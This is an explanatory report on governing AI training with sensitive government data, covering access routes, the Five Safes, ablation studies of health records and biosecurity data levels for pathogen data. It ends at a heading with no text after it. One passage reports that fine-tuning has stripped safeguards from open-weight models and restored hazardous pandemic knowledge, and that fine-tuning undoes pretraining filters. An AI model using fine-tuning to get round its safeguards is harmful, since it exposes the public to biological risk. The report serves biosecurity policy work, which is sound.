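# Structured access to sensitive government datasets for training AI models

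## What governments hold and what training does with it

Governments hold large collections of data that could make artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable, and some of these collections are sensitive. A sensitive government dataset is one that a public body holds or funds and whose unrestricted release could harm people, security or public trust. The body that holds the dataset and answers for its use is its custodian. Structured access falls between publishing such data and withholding them. A public body lets others use the data under set conditions on who may use them, how and for what purpose. Here the purpose is training, in which a model developer (a company, laboratory or research group) builds an AI model from data.

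Most government data is a by-product of governing. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) traces it to civil registration, health care, schools, business registers, policing, state research and the census. Much of this data is harmless. In Colombia, for example, the government pooled non-personal data with an international charity and farmers' collectives to build an app that advises farmers on their crops.

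Demand for government data is rising. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called high-quality data a "national strategic asset". Four months later, President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) told the Department of Energy to build a platform that trains scientific models on federal research datasets. Scientific American reported that these include datasets held by NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

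### Whom disclosure would harm

If health or administrative records leak, the individuals they describe bear the harm. An employer might learn of someone's diagnosis, or a violent former partner might find their address. Leaked genomic data also exposes relatives, who share much of the same sequence.

Careless sharing also erodes public trust in the custodian. In late 2015 the National Health Service (NHS) in Britain gave the personal health information of 1.6 million patients to the AI company DeepMind, which was developing an app to diagnose acute kidney injury faster. Adams and colleagues recount that the parties did not follow the safeguards, and that the project drew a public backlash and sanctions from oversight bodies once it became known. In 2021 the Nigerian government transferred its social protection database to a contractor, whose algorithm picked out people eligible for pandemic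 cash payments. The people on such a list are poor, and few are in a position to object.

Pathogen data can endanger anyone, though the people at risk do not appear in the dataset. The data consist of virus genomes, protein structures and laboratory measurements of how a mutation changes a virus's ability to spread or evade immunity. They are dual-use because they serve vaccine research but could also help someone make a virus more harmful. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue against open access by default for a narrow subset of newly created pathogen data, which they rank on a five-step scale called the Biosecurity Data Levels. They would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted.

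Classified material includes surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Disclosing it could expose intelligence officers, their sources and soldiers in the field. A leak can do damage even if it never reaches the public. daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of a model that reveals an operative's identity to military users without the right clearance. Experts in that reporting thought leaks to the public internet were manageable, but that it would be harder to control what passes between departments with different clearance levels.

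### Training, weights and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind at issue here consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights usually start out random. A training program feeds in a piece of data, say the opening of a clinical note, has the model predict what comes next and measures how far the prediction misses. It then calculates, for every weight, which way a small change would shrink the error, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. In symbols, each step is

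*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

where *w* stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient (how steeply the error rises as each weight rises) and *η* for a small step size. The program repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

A model's weights hold the accumulated effect of many small adjustments made during training, rather than the records themselves as files. Most of that effect reflects patterns common to many examples, but some individual records leave a trace distinct enough for an outsider to recover, a problem researchers call memorisation.

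Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts with a model that already works, which the developer trains further on a smaller, chosen dataset at a fraction of the original cost. This matters to custodians because a developer with a capable general model may lack only the special data that a government holds. For example, Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but its developers left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Some of the researchers behind the Biosecurity Data Levels later fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was better than the original at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

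Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well as add skills. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), it has removed safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. Anyone with a copy of the weights can both run the model and change it.

### Why training differs from ordinary analysis

An epidemiologist who analyses hospital records usually takes away a table or a few coefficients, which a second person can check. A developer who trains a model on the same records takes away a file of perhaps billions of numbers. Nobody can tell what the file contains by looking at it, and it is as easy to copy as any other file.

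Training also differs from letting a finished model read documents. A model that answers a question about a secret report retains nothing of it afterwards, because its weights don't change. Models on US classified networks worked this way when the Pentagon began planning to let companies train on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Surveillance reports would then become part of what the model has learned, and that information would be present wherever the model is used.

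Training also requires more detailed data. Statistical offices have long protected people by publishing totals and averages instead of individual records. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) warn that aggregated data are generally unsuitable for training, because aggregation removes the detail and variance that a model learns from. A custodian that wants a useful model therefore has to let the training program use something close to the raw records.

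Some public bodies already treat the resulting weights as a form of the data. In March 2025 NIH, the main US funder of medical research, classed models trained on its controlled human genomic data as "Data Derivatives". NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) barred approved users from sharing such a model or its weights with anyone except collaborators who were also approved users, and from keeping it after the project closed. NIH called this a temporary pause while it sought public comment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a case-by-case view. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the board counts a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood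 of getting personal data out of it, whether by extraction or by ordinary queries.

Checking for anonymity addresses only one of the dangers. With a model trained on health records, the main fear is that someone will extract a patient's information. A model trained on pathogen data can be dangerous even if it has memorised nothing, because of the general skill it has acquired. Deleting names or limiting how much any single record influences the model helps protect patients but does little to make pathogen data safer to train on. Classified material can pose both risks.

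### Four routes to the data

A custodian that decides to allow training can choose among four routes, which run here from the least control to the most.

Open release means publishing the data for anyone to copy and use, as statistical agencies do with public use files. The custodian can't control what happens to the data after release, so it must build in all the protection beforehand.

Under tiered licensing, the custodian gives approved recipients copies of the data, with stricter contracts for more sensitive data. NIH broadly follows this model for controlled genomic data. A researcher applies, signs a data use agreement, and may not share the data with anyone not named in the application. The custodian keeps a legal claim over the copy but no longer has physical control of it.

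In a trusted research environment (TRE), the data stays on the custodian's system. Approved users bring their code to it, and only checked results come out. OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank in Wales and the US National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which calls its service an "enclave", all run on this model. Bloomfield and colleagues take these services as evidence that the approach scales, but note that none of them has hosted large AI training runs. There is also an engineering argument for the arrangement. The UK government recommends placing computing power close to the data because moving petabytes across networks is one of the biggest bottlenecks in training.

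A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment from which nobody can freely copy the data. The term can refer to a guarded facility, such as the accredited data centres in the Pentagon plan, where a copy of a company's model would be paired with classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with clearance. The term can also refer to a hardware-protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's administrators. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that nobody has solved the problem of keeping data durably hidden this way throughout a research project, and that it may be impossible.

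| Route | Where the data are | Where the computation runs | Where the trained model ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | With anyone who wants a copy | On the developer's machines | With the developer, free of conditions |
| Tiered licensing | With the custodian and each licensee | On the licensee's machines | With the licensee, subject to contract |
| Trusted research environment | On the custodian's system | On the custodian's system | Inside, unless the custodian approves its export |
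| Secure enclave | Inside the guarded facility or protected hardware | In the same sealed place | Inside, or with users whom the custodian clears |

The last column is the least settled. A custodian can keep every record on its own system and still lose control if it allows the model's weights to be moved off that system (model export).

### The Five Safes

Custodians of confidential data already have a common way of judging such arrangements. The Five Safes began as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at Britain's Office for National Statistics, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). *The Five Safes*, the framework's own website, sets out a question under each heading:

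- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? A study of NHS records, for instance, has to be in the public interest.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust the users? A TRE may require training in data protection before it opens an account.
- Safe data: could the data themselves identify someone? UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, from a TRE for long-running British population studies, rules out direct identifiers such as names and dates of birth.
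- Safe settings: does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? One measure is to run all work on isolated machines that nobody can reach from the internet.
- Safe outputs: do the results give anyone away? At the University of Dundee's health data centre, staff review every result and let only summary data leave, as the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* describes.

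Custodians consider the answers together. The *Five Safe Framework* from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, likens them to adjustable controls, so a custodian can allow more detailed data if it sets stricter limits on where the data is used or who can use it. That flexibility suits training, which needs detailed records.

Two of the questions fit training less well. "Safe data" is usually about whether people can be identified, but a virus genome is sensitive because of the harm it could help cause, so Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a TRE sort biological data by hazard instead. "Safe outputs" presupposes statistical results that a reviewer can read. Dundee extends its review to the outputs of AI models, but a complete set of weights is much harder to review than a summary table. For models trained on high-hazard pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose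 barring the export of raw weights altogether.

### Where the term "structured access" comes from

The term "structured access" comes from a debate about whether AI developers should publish their models or keep them secret. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed letting people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model itself. The early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and let approved customers query over the internet. Such an arrangement needs use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting round those rules by altering the model or building their own.

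Shevlane's argument rests on software being both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Someone who shares it as information cannot take it back, and recipients can easily pass it on. Selective disclosure works tolerably well for facts. Shevlane's example is personal medical data, where a custodian can reveal some items and withhold others. Selective disclosure works badly for "how to" knowledge, because someone who knows enough for the beneficial uses generally knows enough for the harmful ones. Health records are mostly facts, while functional data on dangerous viruses is mostly "how to" knowledge, which is a reason to expect redaction to work better for health records.

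The idea also applies to data, with the roles changed. The custodian holds the resource, and the developer is the outsider who wants to use it. Use controls become rules about who may train, on which records and for what purpose, and controls on reproduction become limits on copying the data. The analogy fails once training ends, because a customer who queries GPT-3 gets an answer, whereas a developer who trains on a dataset gets a new model, which is both information and a tool. The developer can therefore obtain what the model learned from the data without ever holding the data. To prevent that, the custodian has to set terms for the weights too, for example by keeping the model on its own servers and answering queries from there. The Genesis Mission order likewise calls for standard agreements on model-sharing as well as data use.

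### What a state has to weigh

For any dataset and route, a state has to estimate how much capability the training would add, how much harm it would make possible, and how much of the arrangement it could later revoke. The added capability is the improvement over what the developer could achieve without the data. The harm includes both the records someone might extract and harmful uses of the model's new skills. Capability and potential harm tend to rise together with dual-use data, since a model that can predict how a virus will escape immunity is useful to both vaccine designers and attackers.

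The balance of benefit and harm can also change after the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing then saves lives. Shevlane instead argues for caution, because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and depend on other technologies and on people's willingness to misuse it. The less certain a state is about benefit and harm, the more it gains from being able to reverse its decision. Open release removes that ability immediately, but a custodian that still holds the only copies of the data and the weights can end access to both.

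## Measuring what a dataset adds to a model

A high score for a model trained on hospital records means little by itself, because the same model might have scored almost as well without them. What a custodian needs to know is the marginal value of the dataset: the performance of a model trained with it minus the performance of the same model trained without it. In symbols,

*V* = *S*(*B* + *D*) − *S*(*B*)

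where *D* is the dataset in question, *B* is the data the developer already has, and *S* is the score that a model reaches on a chosen test after training on the data in brackets.

An experiment called an ablation measures *V*. The experimenter trains two models that differ only in whether their training data included *D*, then tests both on cases neither has seen. If the model with more data also trains for longer, some of its lead comes from the extra computation, so a fair design gives both models the same amount of training by repeating the smaller dataset. Results also vary by chance because the weights start out random, so a careful experimenter runs each version several times and checks that the difference between versions is larger than the spread among repeats. The same design can measure how much a dataset adds to a model's dangerous capabilities, as in experiments that withhold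 viral data from a biological model.

### What health records add

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an ablation with records from Taiwan's National Health Insurance Research Database. The study used data on over 3 million Taiwanese patients from 1996 to 2013 and another 2 million patients from several US states. Each patient's history became a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The model first learned to predict the next code (pretraining), then to predict whether a patient would develop one of 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases a year later (fine-tuning).

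For the ablation, the researchers used a small model with 160 million weights and tested it on US patients. They varied only the pretraining data, and every pretrained version processed 6 billion codes in total. The last column gives the share of future cases the model caught, averaged over the 11 diseases, with the alarm threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the people who stayed free of the disease.

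| Pretraining data | Distinct codes | Future cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.3% |
| Taiwan only | 6 billion | 36.6% |
| US only | 100 million, repeated 60 times | 39.0% |
| Both | 3 billion from Taiwan, plus 100 million from the US repeated 30 times | 40.2% |

The Taiwanese records raised performance by 2.3 percentage points for a developer with no other pretraining data, but by only 1.2 points for one that already had the US records. Relevance also mattered more than volume. The US records improved performance on US patients more than the Taiwanese records did, even though the Taiwanese records had 60 times as many distinct codes.

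Suppose a health service screens a million people, of whom 10,000 will develop a given disease. A gain of 1.2 points means the better model identifies 120 more of them, with the same 9,900 false alarms. Whether that justifies opening a national database depends on how much earlier treatment helps those 120 people.

Some individual results go against the averages. For kidney cancer, adding the Taiwanese records to the US ones lowered the share of cases caught from 24.6% to 20.7%, though this may be noise because the fine-tuning data contained fewer than 3,000 kidney cancer cases. The model in the "None" row still learned from labelled US records during fine-tuning, so the table shows only what the pretraining records add, which is less than the value of health records as a whole.

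### What happens with more records

The largest experiment of this kind used a private collection. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Comet on Epic Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use software from the company Epic. The training data covered 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients, and the models had 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion weights.

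Comet forecasts by simulating many continuations of a patient's history, one event at a time. If a stroke occurs within two years in 6 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 10%. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each task alone. The largest Comet scored 0.770 at predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days, against 0.717 for the best single-task model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comet did worse than a single-task model on every diagnosis task for patients under treatment for high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why. Larger versions did better almost everywhere, and performance on most tasks had not yet levelled off.

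Both teams also worked out how much data a larger model needs. For several fixed computing budgets *C*, they trained models of different sizes and noted which size gave the lowest error. Waxler and colleagues found that the best number of weights grew as *C*^0.520 and the best amount of training data as *C*^0.512, so ten times the computation calls for a model about 3.3 times larger and about 3.3 times as much data. Sun and colleagues got exponents of 0.34 and 0.69, which means a model 2.2 times larger and 4.9 times as much data. By either estimate, larger computing budgets require more records, and the largest Comet had already gone through its training records about 12 times.

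These results don't give a value for *V*. The single-task models compared with Comet were also trained on records of Cosmos patients, so the comparison tests a change in method, with the source of records held constant. It shows that a large pool of records can support a capable model, but not how much worse a developer would do without that pool, or how much a government database would add to it. Only health systems that contribute to Cosmos can use it. A developer with that kind of access probably has less to gain from a national health database than a start-up with no records.

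### Government data that developers already have

Developers of general language models already have much of the public web, including government websites. Retraining one of these models without those sites would be too expensive for most outside researchers. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, instead used machine unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress what a finished model learned from chosen material. It used this method on a selection of models to suppress what they had learned from gov.uk websites, then compared answers to questions citizens might ask. The websites affected the answers, more for some subjects than others. Unlearning can leave traces of the material or damage related knowledge, so this method gives only a rough estimate of *V*.

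The Open Data Institute (ODI) got a very different result for the statistics on data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal. Models correctly referenced the portal's figures in only five of 195 test queries. The ODI attributes this to the format the portal uses to describe its datasets, which is not fully supported by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training.

A model can train on a table and still fail to recall a particular number from it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the data were missing from its training data. Either way, open release had done little to get these figures into the models' answers.

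### Quality, format and documentation

An ablation measures a dataset in its current condition. In US data a drug such as paracetamol may have one code, while Taiwanese insurance claims may use hundreds of billing codes for it. A model would treat these codes as unrelated, so Sun and colleagues translated everything into a shared set of codes before training. They used official conversion tables where these existed, then suggestions from a language model, then approximate text matching.

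They also found that a poor choice of format can make good data look worthless. In a test on breast cancer, the 160-million-weight model caught 32.6% of future cases after pretraining on codes. When the researchers replaced the codes with their written names and pretrained from scratch, the model caught only 24.6%, fewer than the 27.6% caught by a text-based model with no pretraining. The model pretrained on text had mostly learned to complete the names of codes, which is easy and medically useless. A custodian who saw only the text experiment would conclude that pretraining on the records makes a model worse.

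Documentation matters for similar reasons. The UK government's guidelines on AI-ready data group the requirements under four headings: technical format, quality of the data and their descriptions, organisation, and legal and ethical compliance. A self-assessment checklist includes questions about whether the team knows what each field means, where the data came from, what biases the data have and whether training is a permitted use. Some of these questions are hard to answer years later. The National Archives, for example, tries to preserve the order in which the original office kept its records, because much of a document's meaning comes from the documents around it.

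Preparing a dataset can also lower its value. One government AI team cited in the guidelines found that removing personal details from a mixed collection of documents risked making the data less useful. The custodian should therefore run the ablation on the version it would release to the developer, because a result from the raw records would overstate the benefit.

### A general model or a specialised one

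The value of a dataset also depends on which test the state cares about. Hospital codes may greatly improve a model's forecasts of heart failure without improving a chatbot's grammar.

The evidence favours specialised training for narrow medical predictions, with some reservations. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on written versions of the same patient histories. Among US patients, Qwen2.5, a general model with 3 billion weights, caught 25.1% of future cases, and the biomedical model BioMedLM caught 15.9%. The specialised model caught 36.9% with about a twentieth as many weights as Qwen2.5. However, both language models are tiny by today's standards and the written format put them at a disadvantage, so the comparison doesn't show how a leading general model would do.

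Results for medical images are more mixed. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), specialist models often outperformed general ones on the kinds of image they had trained on, but not on every dataset, and they did poorly on rare kinds. The paper suggests that adapting a strong general model may be enough for some health systems with little money. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes using both, with a general model coordinating the work while specialist models read scans and physiological signals. A custodian considering that arrangement should measure what the data add to the combined system, because a better specialist model may not change the final decision.

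Norway wanted general models that write good Norwegian, and it tested how much copyrighted text helped before paying for it. Publishers complained in late 2023 that their material was being used for training, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to base compensation on. The library's research project, Mímir, found that copyrighted text had substantial value. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) cites that finding as the basis for a licence between the library and Kopinor, which represents Norwegian rightsholders. Under the licence, the library pays 45 million kroner a year to train language models on press text, excluding specialised models that could deliver news services.

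The text is copyrighted rather than secret, but the same order of events would work for sensitive data. The agreement also reflects the value of a collection as a whole. Rightsholders may withdraw their works, but the library relies on the remaining text being representative in volume, language, genre and period.

### Are government archives a large untapped resource?

Advocates of wider access think governments hold very valuable data that they underuse. Johnson and Refsum (2025), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, a report from the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network, argue that British public services have plenty of data but learn little from it. Tax, welfare, school and health records are held in separate departments, and researchers wait a long time for access. Johnson and Refsum want a National Data Library that links the records but leaves them with their current departments.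 They see the US and China as dominant in general-purpose AI, and think Britain's best chance is in specialised models for fields where its data are strongest.

Their economic case starts with ten high-impact uses of linked data, which would cost up to £200 million and return over £1 billion, based on the ratio of benefits to costs in an existing programme of research on administrative data. They also cite a longer-run estimate of £319 billion in benefits by 2050, or about £13 billion a year. These figures cover all the benefits of better access, including better policy research and faster clinical trials. None comes from comparing a model trained on the records with one trained without them, so they are weak evidence for the value of training models on the records.

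A trial with open data gives more reason for doubt. The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes NDL-Lite, a prototype of the library that put over 100,000 files from six public sources in one place for AI agents to search. The agents had difficulty using government data and often looked for information elsewhere.

Elena Simperl, the institute's research director, writes in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* that many datasets had vague titles and little or no description. A search for crime statistics mostly returned local releases that nobody could combine into a national picture, and one important Home Office dataset on the portal dated from 2018. Figures from the Office for National Statistics worked much better because they had clear titles and a standard format.

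NDL-Lite tested whether agents could look things up, which is different from training on the data. It also used only open data, whereas Johnson and Refsum are mainly interested in linked records that few outsiders can access. They could reply that people ignore the open data because the most useful records are still restricted. That may be right, since detailed health records have improved predictions in experiments and a spreadsheet of council spending probably would not. But the neglect of open data shows that access alone does not lead people to use it.

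Part of the archive is not ready for any access. The UK government's guidelines report that the environment department still runs over 500 services on paper forms, and that the National Archives is concerned about digitising historical records that lack descriptions. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) describes a joint project with the National Archives to find out whether its legal data can be prepared for AI. Much of what governments hold can fairly be called untapped, but calling it a large resource is a guess until someone measures what each dataset adds for each purpose.

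### A small trial before wider access

A custodian can measure what a dataset adds to a model without releasing the data by running an ablation inside a trusted research environment (TRE). The developer brings its training code and, if it has one, its existing model. The developer can write and debug the code on synthetic records, which imitate the structure of the real ones, before anyone opens the real dataset.

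The custodian and the developer should first agree on a test and on the smallest gain that would justify wider access. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, almost any improvement can look like enough. The custodian then sets aside some patients' records for the test and keeps them out of all training. The baseline data, *B*, must be the best the developer can get elsewhere, because a weak baseline would make the custodian's data look more valuable than they are.

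Next, the developer trains the same small model on several amounts of data, for example 0%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the custodian's records, with three runs for each amount. Sun and colleagues put the pretraining time for a 160-million-weight model at about 16 hours on one A100, a common AI processor. Twelve such runs would take about eight days on one processor, so the test need not be expensive.

Choosing a test for health records takes particular care. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* that repeated events can inflate scores. A patient with diabetes gets the same diagnosis code at repeated visits, so predicting the next one takes no skill. Evaluators should count only first diagnoses. They should also report results for separate groups of patients, because an average gain can hide a group that gains nothing. Waxler and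 colleagues did not report results by group for Comet.

The test would be different for a general model that answers questions about public services. The Open Data Institute has built one from over 22,000 synthetic questions, such as how to apply for a welfare benefit, each matched to the official answer on gov.uk.

Only the table of scores has to leave the TRE, and its staff already know how to check tables. The trial models stay inside, where the custodian can delete them.

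A small trial can still miss a dataset's value. Waxler and colleagues found that clinical scores rise along an S-shaped curve as a model's training error falls, and that scores on different tasks start to rise at different points. A small model may be on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, where more data seems to make no difference. A clear gain in the trial is therefore stronger evidence than a null result, and a custodian who sees no gain may want to try one larger model before refusing access.

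How the score changes with sample size also helps the custodian decide how much data to offer. If the score is still rising steeply at 10%, the developer has a case for more records. If it has levelled off by 3%, the custodian can offer that sample and keep everyone else's records out of training.

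## Sorting datasets by the harm they could enable

An ablation can measure how much a dataset adds to a model's dangerous abilities, but someone must first decide which abilities to test for, and a trial that shows a large gain also produces a model with that ability. A custodian therefore needs a way to sort datasets by likely harm before anyone trains on them. Biology has the most developed method.

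### From a feared outcome back to the data

Bloomfield and colleagues start with the outcome they most want to prevent, which is a pandemic among people or its equivalent among animals or plants. They then ask which AI abilities would make that outcome easier to cause. One such "capability of concern" is generating more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. Finally, they ask what kinds of data would teach a model these abilities, and would restrict access more tightly the more dangerous the data is.

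Which data a scheme restricts depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The draft levels focus on pandemics, so they name only viruses. Data on dangerous bacteria and toxins fall into the lowest level by default, even though governments tightly control laboratory work on some of them. A state that also worries about anthrax would have to extend the scheme.

The added harm also depends on what is already available. A dataset that repeats information anyone can download adds little danger, because the baseline *B* already contains it. Benefits should count too. Bloomfield and colleagues intend the levels to rise with the ratio of risk to benefit, but they define the levels only by what a model could learn, so someone would still have to judge each dataset's medical value separately.

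### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list of concerns | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accreditation of the user's identity |
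| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

A dataset ranks higher on the scale the more closely its subject relates to a human pandemic and the more information it contains about what a virus does. The genome alone of a virus that infects people is BDL-1. The same genome paired with laboratory evidence of how well the virus evades human immunity is BDL-3. If the evidence concerns a variant of a potential pandemic virus that evades immunity better than any known natural strain, the data are BDL-4.

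Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the provider logs who takes which data and their stated purpose, and limits how much a user can download in a given time. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks in the data that could help trace a leak. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, users work inside a TRE, with measures as intrusive as facial recognition at the top level. Some of these tools are immature, including hidden marks, which are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

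The BDL names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. An experiment in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level doesn't necessarily produce BDL-4 data.

One reason to leave most biological data at BDL-0 is that open data has led to useful models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over decades. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of part of a US National Academies report, cites this example and relays the report's advice to invest in good datasets and monitor for new ones that might signal a dangerous ability, rather than restrict data broadly. Narrow rules are also easier to run, since every extra dataset under control means more applications to review and more researchers waiting.

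More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which called for some system of data access control, according to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The levels are a smaller group's proposal for that system. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported instead that the more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself.

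### What models lose when developers withhold data

There is little point in sorting datasets by harm unless withholding them affects the model. Several developers have left hazardous data out of training, and their results show that doing so does affect models, though unevenly.

ESM3 is a family of models that learn from the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins. Before openly releasing a version with 1.4 billion weights, its developers removed proteins unique to viruses and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025) reports a total of 10.6 million removed sequences, which is small beside the 2.78 billion natural proteins in the training data (*Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*).

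The developers also trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of computation. They had both models rank mutations by their likely effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Across 28 sets of viral measurements, the average score was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another does about as well as the filtered model. Across 189 non-viral sets, the filter hardly changed the average score, which went from 0.46 to 0.45.

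The filter had much less effect on how well the models predicted the three-dimensional shapes of viral proteins, where the average score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The filter did weaken the ability to rank viral mutations, but that ability was already modest, since even the unfiltered model did worse than an older statistical method.

Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, none of them from viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. Deliberate attempts to generate such proteins produced effectively random output. Evo 2 did well on bacterial and human proteins, which suggests that the missing data caused the weakness. But no unfiltered Evo 2 was available for comparison, so the size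 of the effect is unknown.

In the third case, which concerns text, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general language model would lack knowledge of hazardous biology if the subject was filtered out of its training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each of which had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest filter, the researchers listed technical terms and removed any document that contained at least two of them. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

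The usual test has four possible answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no decline. The questions cover harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so the test measures familiarity with the field, not the ability to build a weapon.

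The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Keeping a sensitive report out of training therefore achieves little if the finished model can retrieve the report.

Fine-tuning can later restore most of the ability that a developer withheld by filtering its training data. This weakens one argument for publishing a model's weights, since developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). It also explains why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data at the source. An openly released model that was not trained on hazardous data is safer if those data are hard to get.

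### Do a model's abilities stay close to its data?

The levels rest on the assumption that a model gains abilities close to what its training data describe. On this view, a model needs sequences from human viruses to generate realistic ones, and it needs functional data, which are measurements of what viruses do, to predict how dangerous a variant will be. Bloomfield and colleagues think functional data matter most because cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that a genome alone is a poor guide to how a virus behaves. If models could gain these abilities from harmless data, the upper levels would provide little protection.

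The best test so far comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with the same amount of training for each. At every size, they trained one model on the full collection of proteins and others on the collection with some or all of the viral proteins removed.

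Larger models mostly did not make up for the missing data by generalising from other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at ranking viral mutations, on the same scale as in the ESM3 test. Models trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The missing data therefore mattered more as the models grew, at least up to 3 billion weights.

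The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. At the largest model size, filtering lowered the score by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral tests. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop. The unfiltered models also predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of any other family, so their scores had further to fall. A small drop for another family could mean that non-viral data made up for the removed data, or that neither model had learned much about that family.

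At the two largest model sizes, filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. This makes sense because the same physics holds proteins together in viruses and yeast cells, so a model can learn it from either.

These results support the first half of the assumption, that viral sequences matter for viral abilities, but leave the second half in some doubt. Maiwald and colleagues withheld sequences, which belong at BDL-1, and did not test functional data. Yet their unfiltered models, trained only on sequences, could rank viral mutations better than chance. So lightly restricted data can give a model some of the ability that the scheme's heavier restrictions are meant to prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the levels would need revision if models generalise well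 enough from such data.

Researchers could settle this by training some models on sequences alone and others on sequences plus functional data, then comparing them on the abilities that define BDL-3. Until someone does, the ranking of the upper levels is a plausible hypothesis. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens or must cover broader sets of biological data.

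### Who would assign the levels

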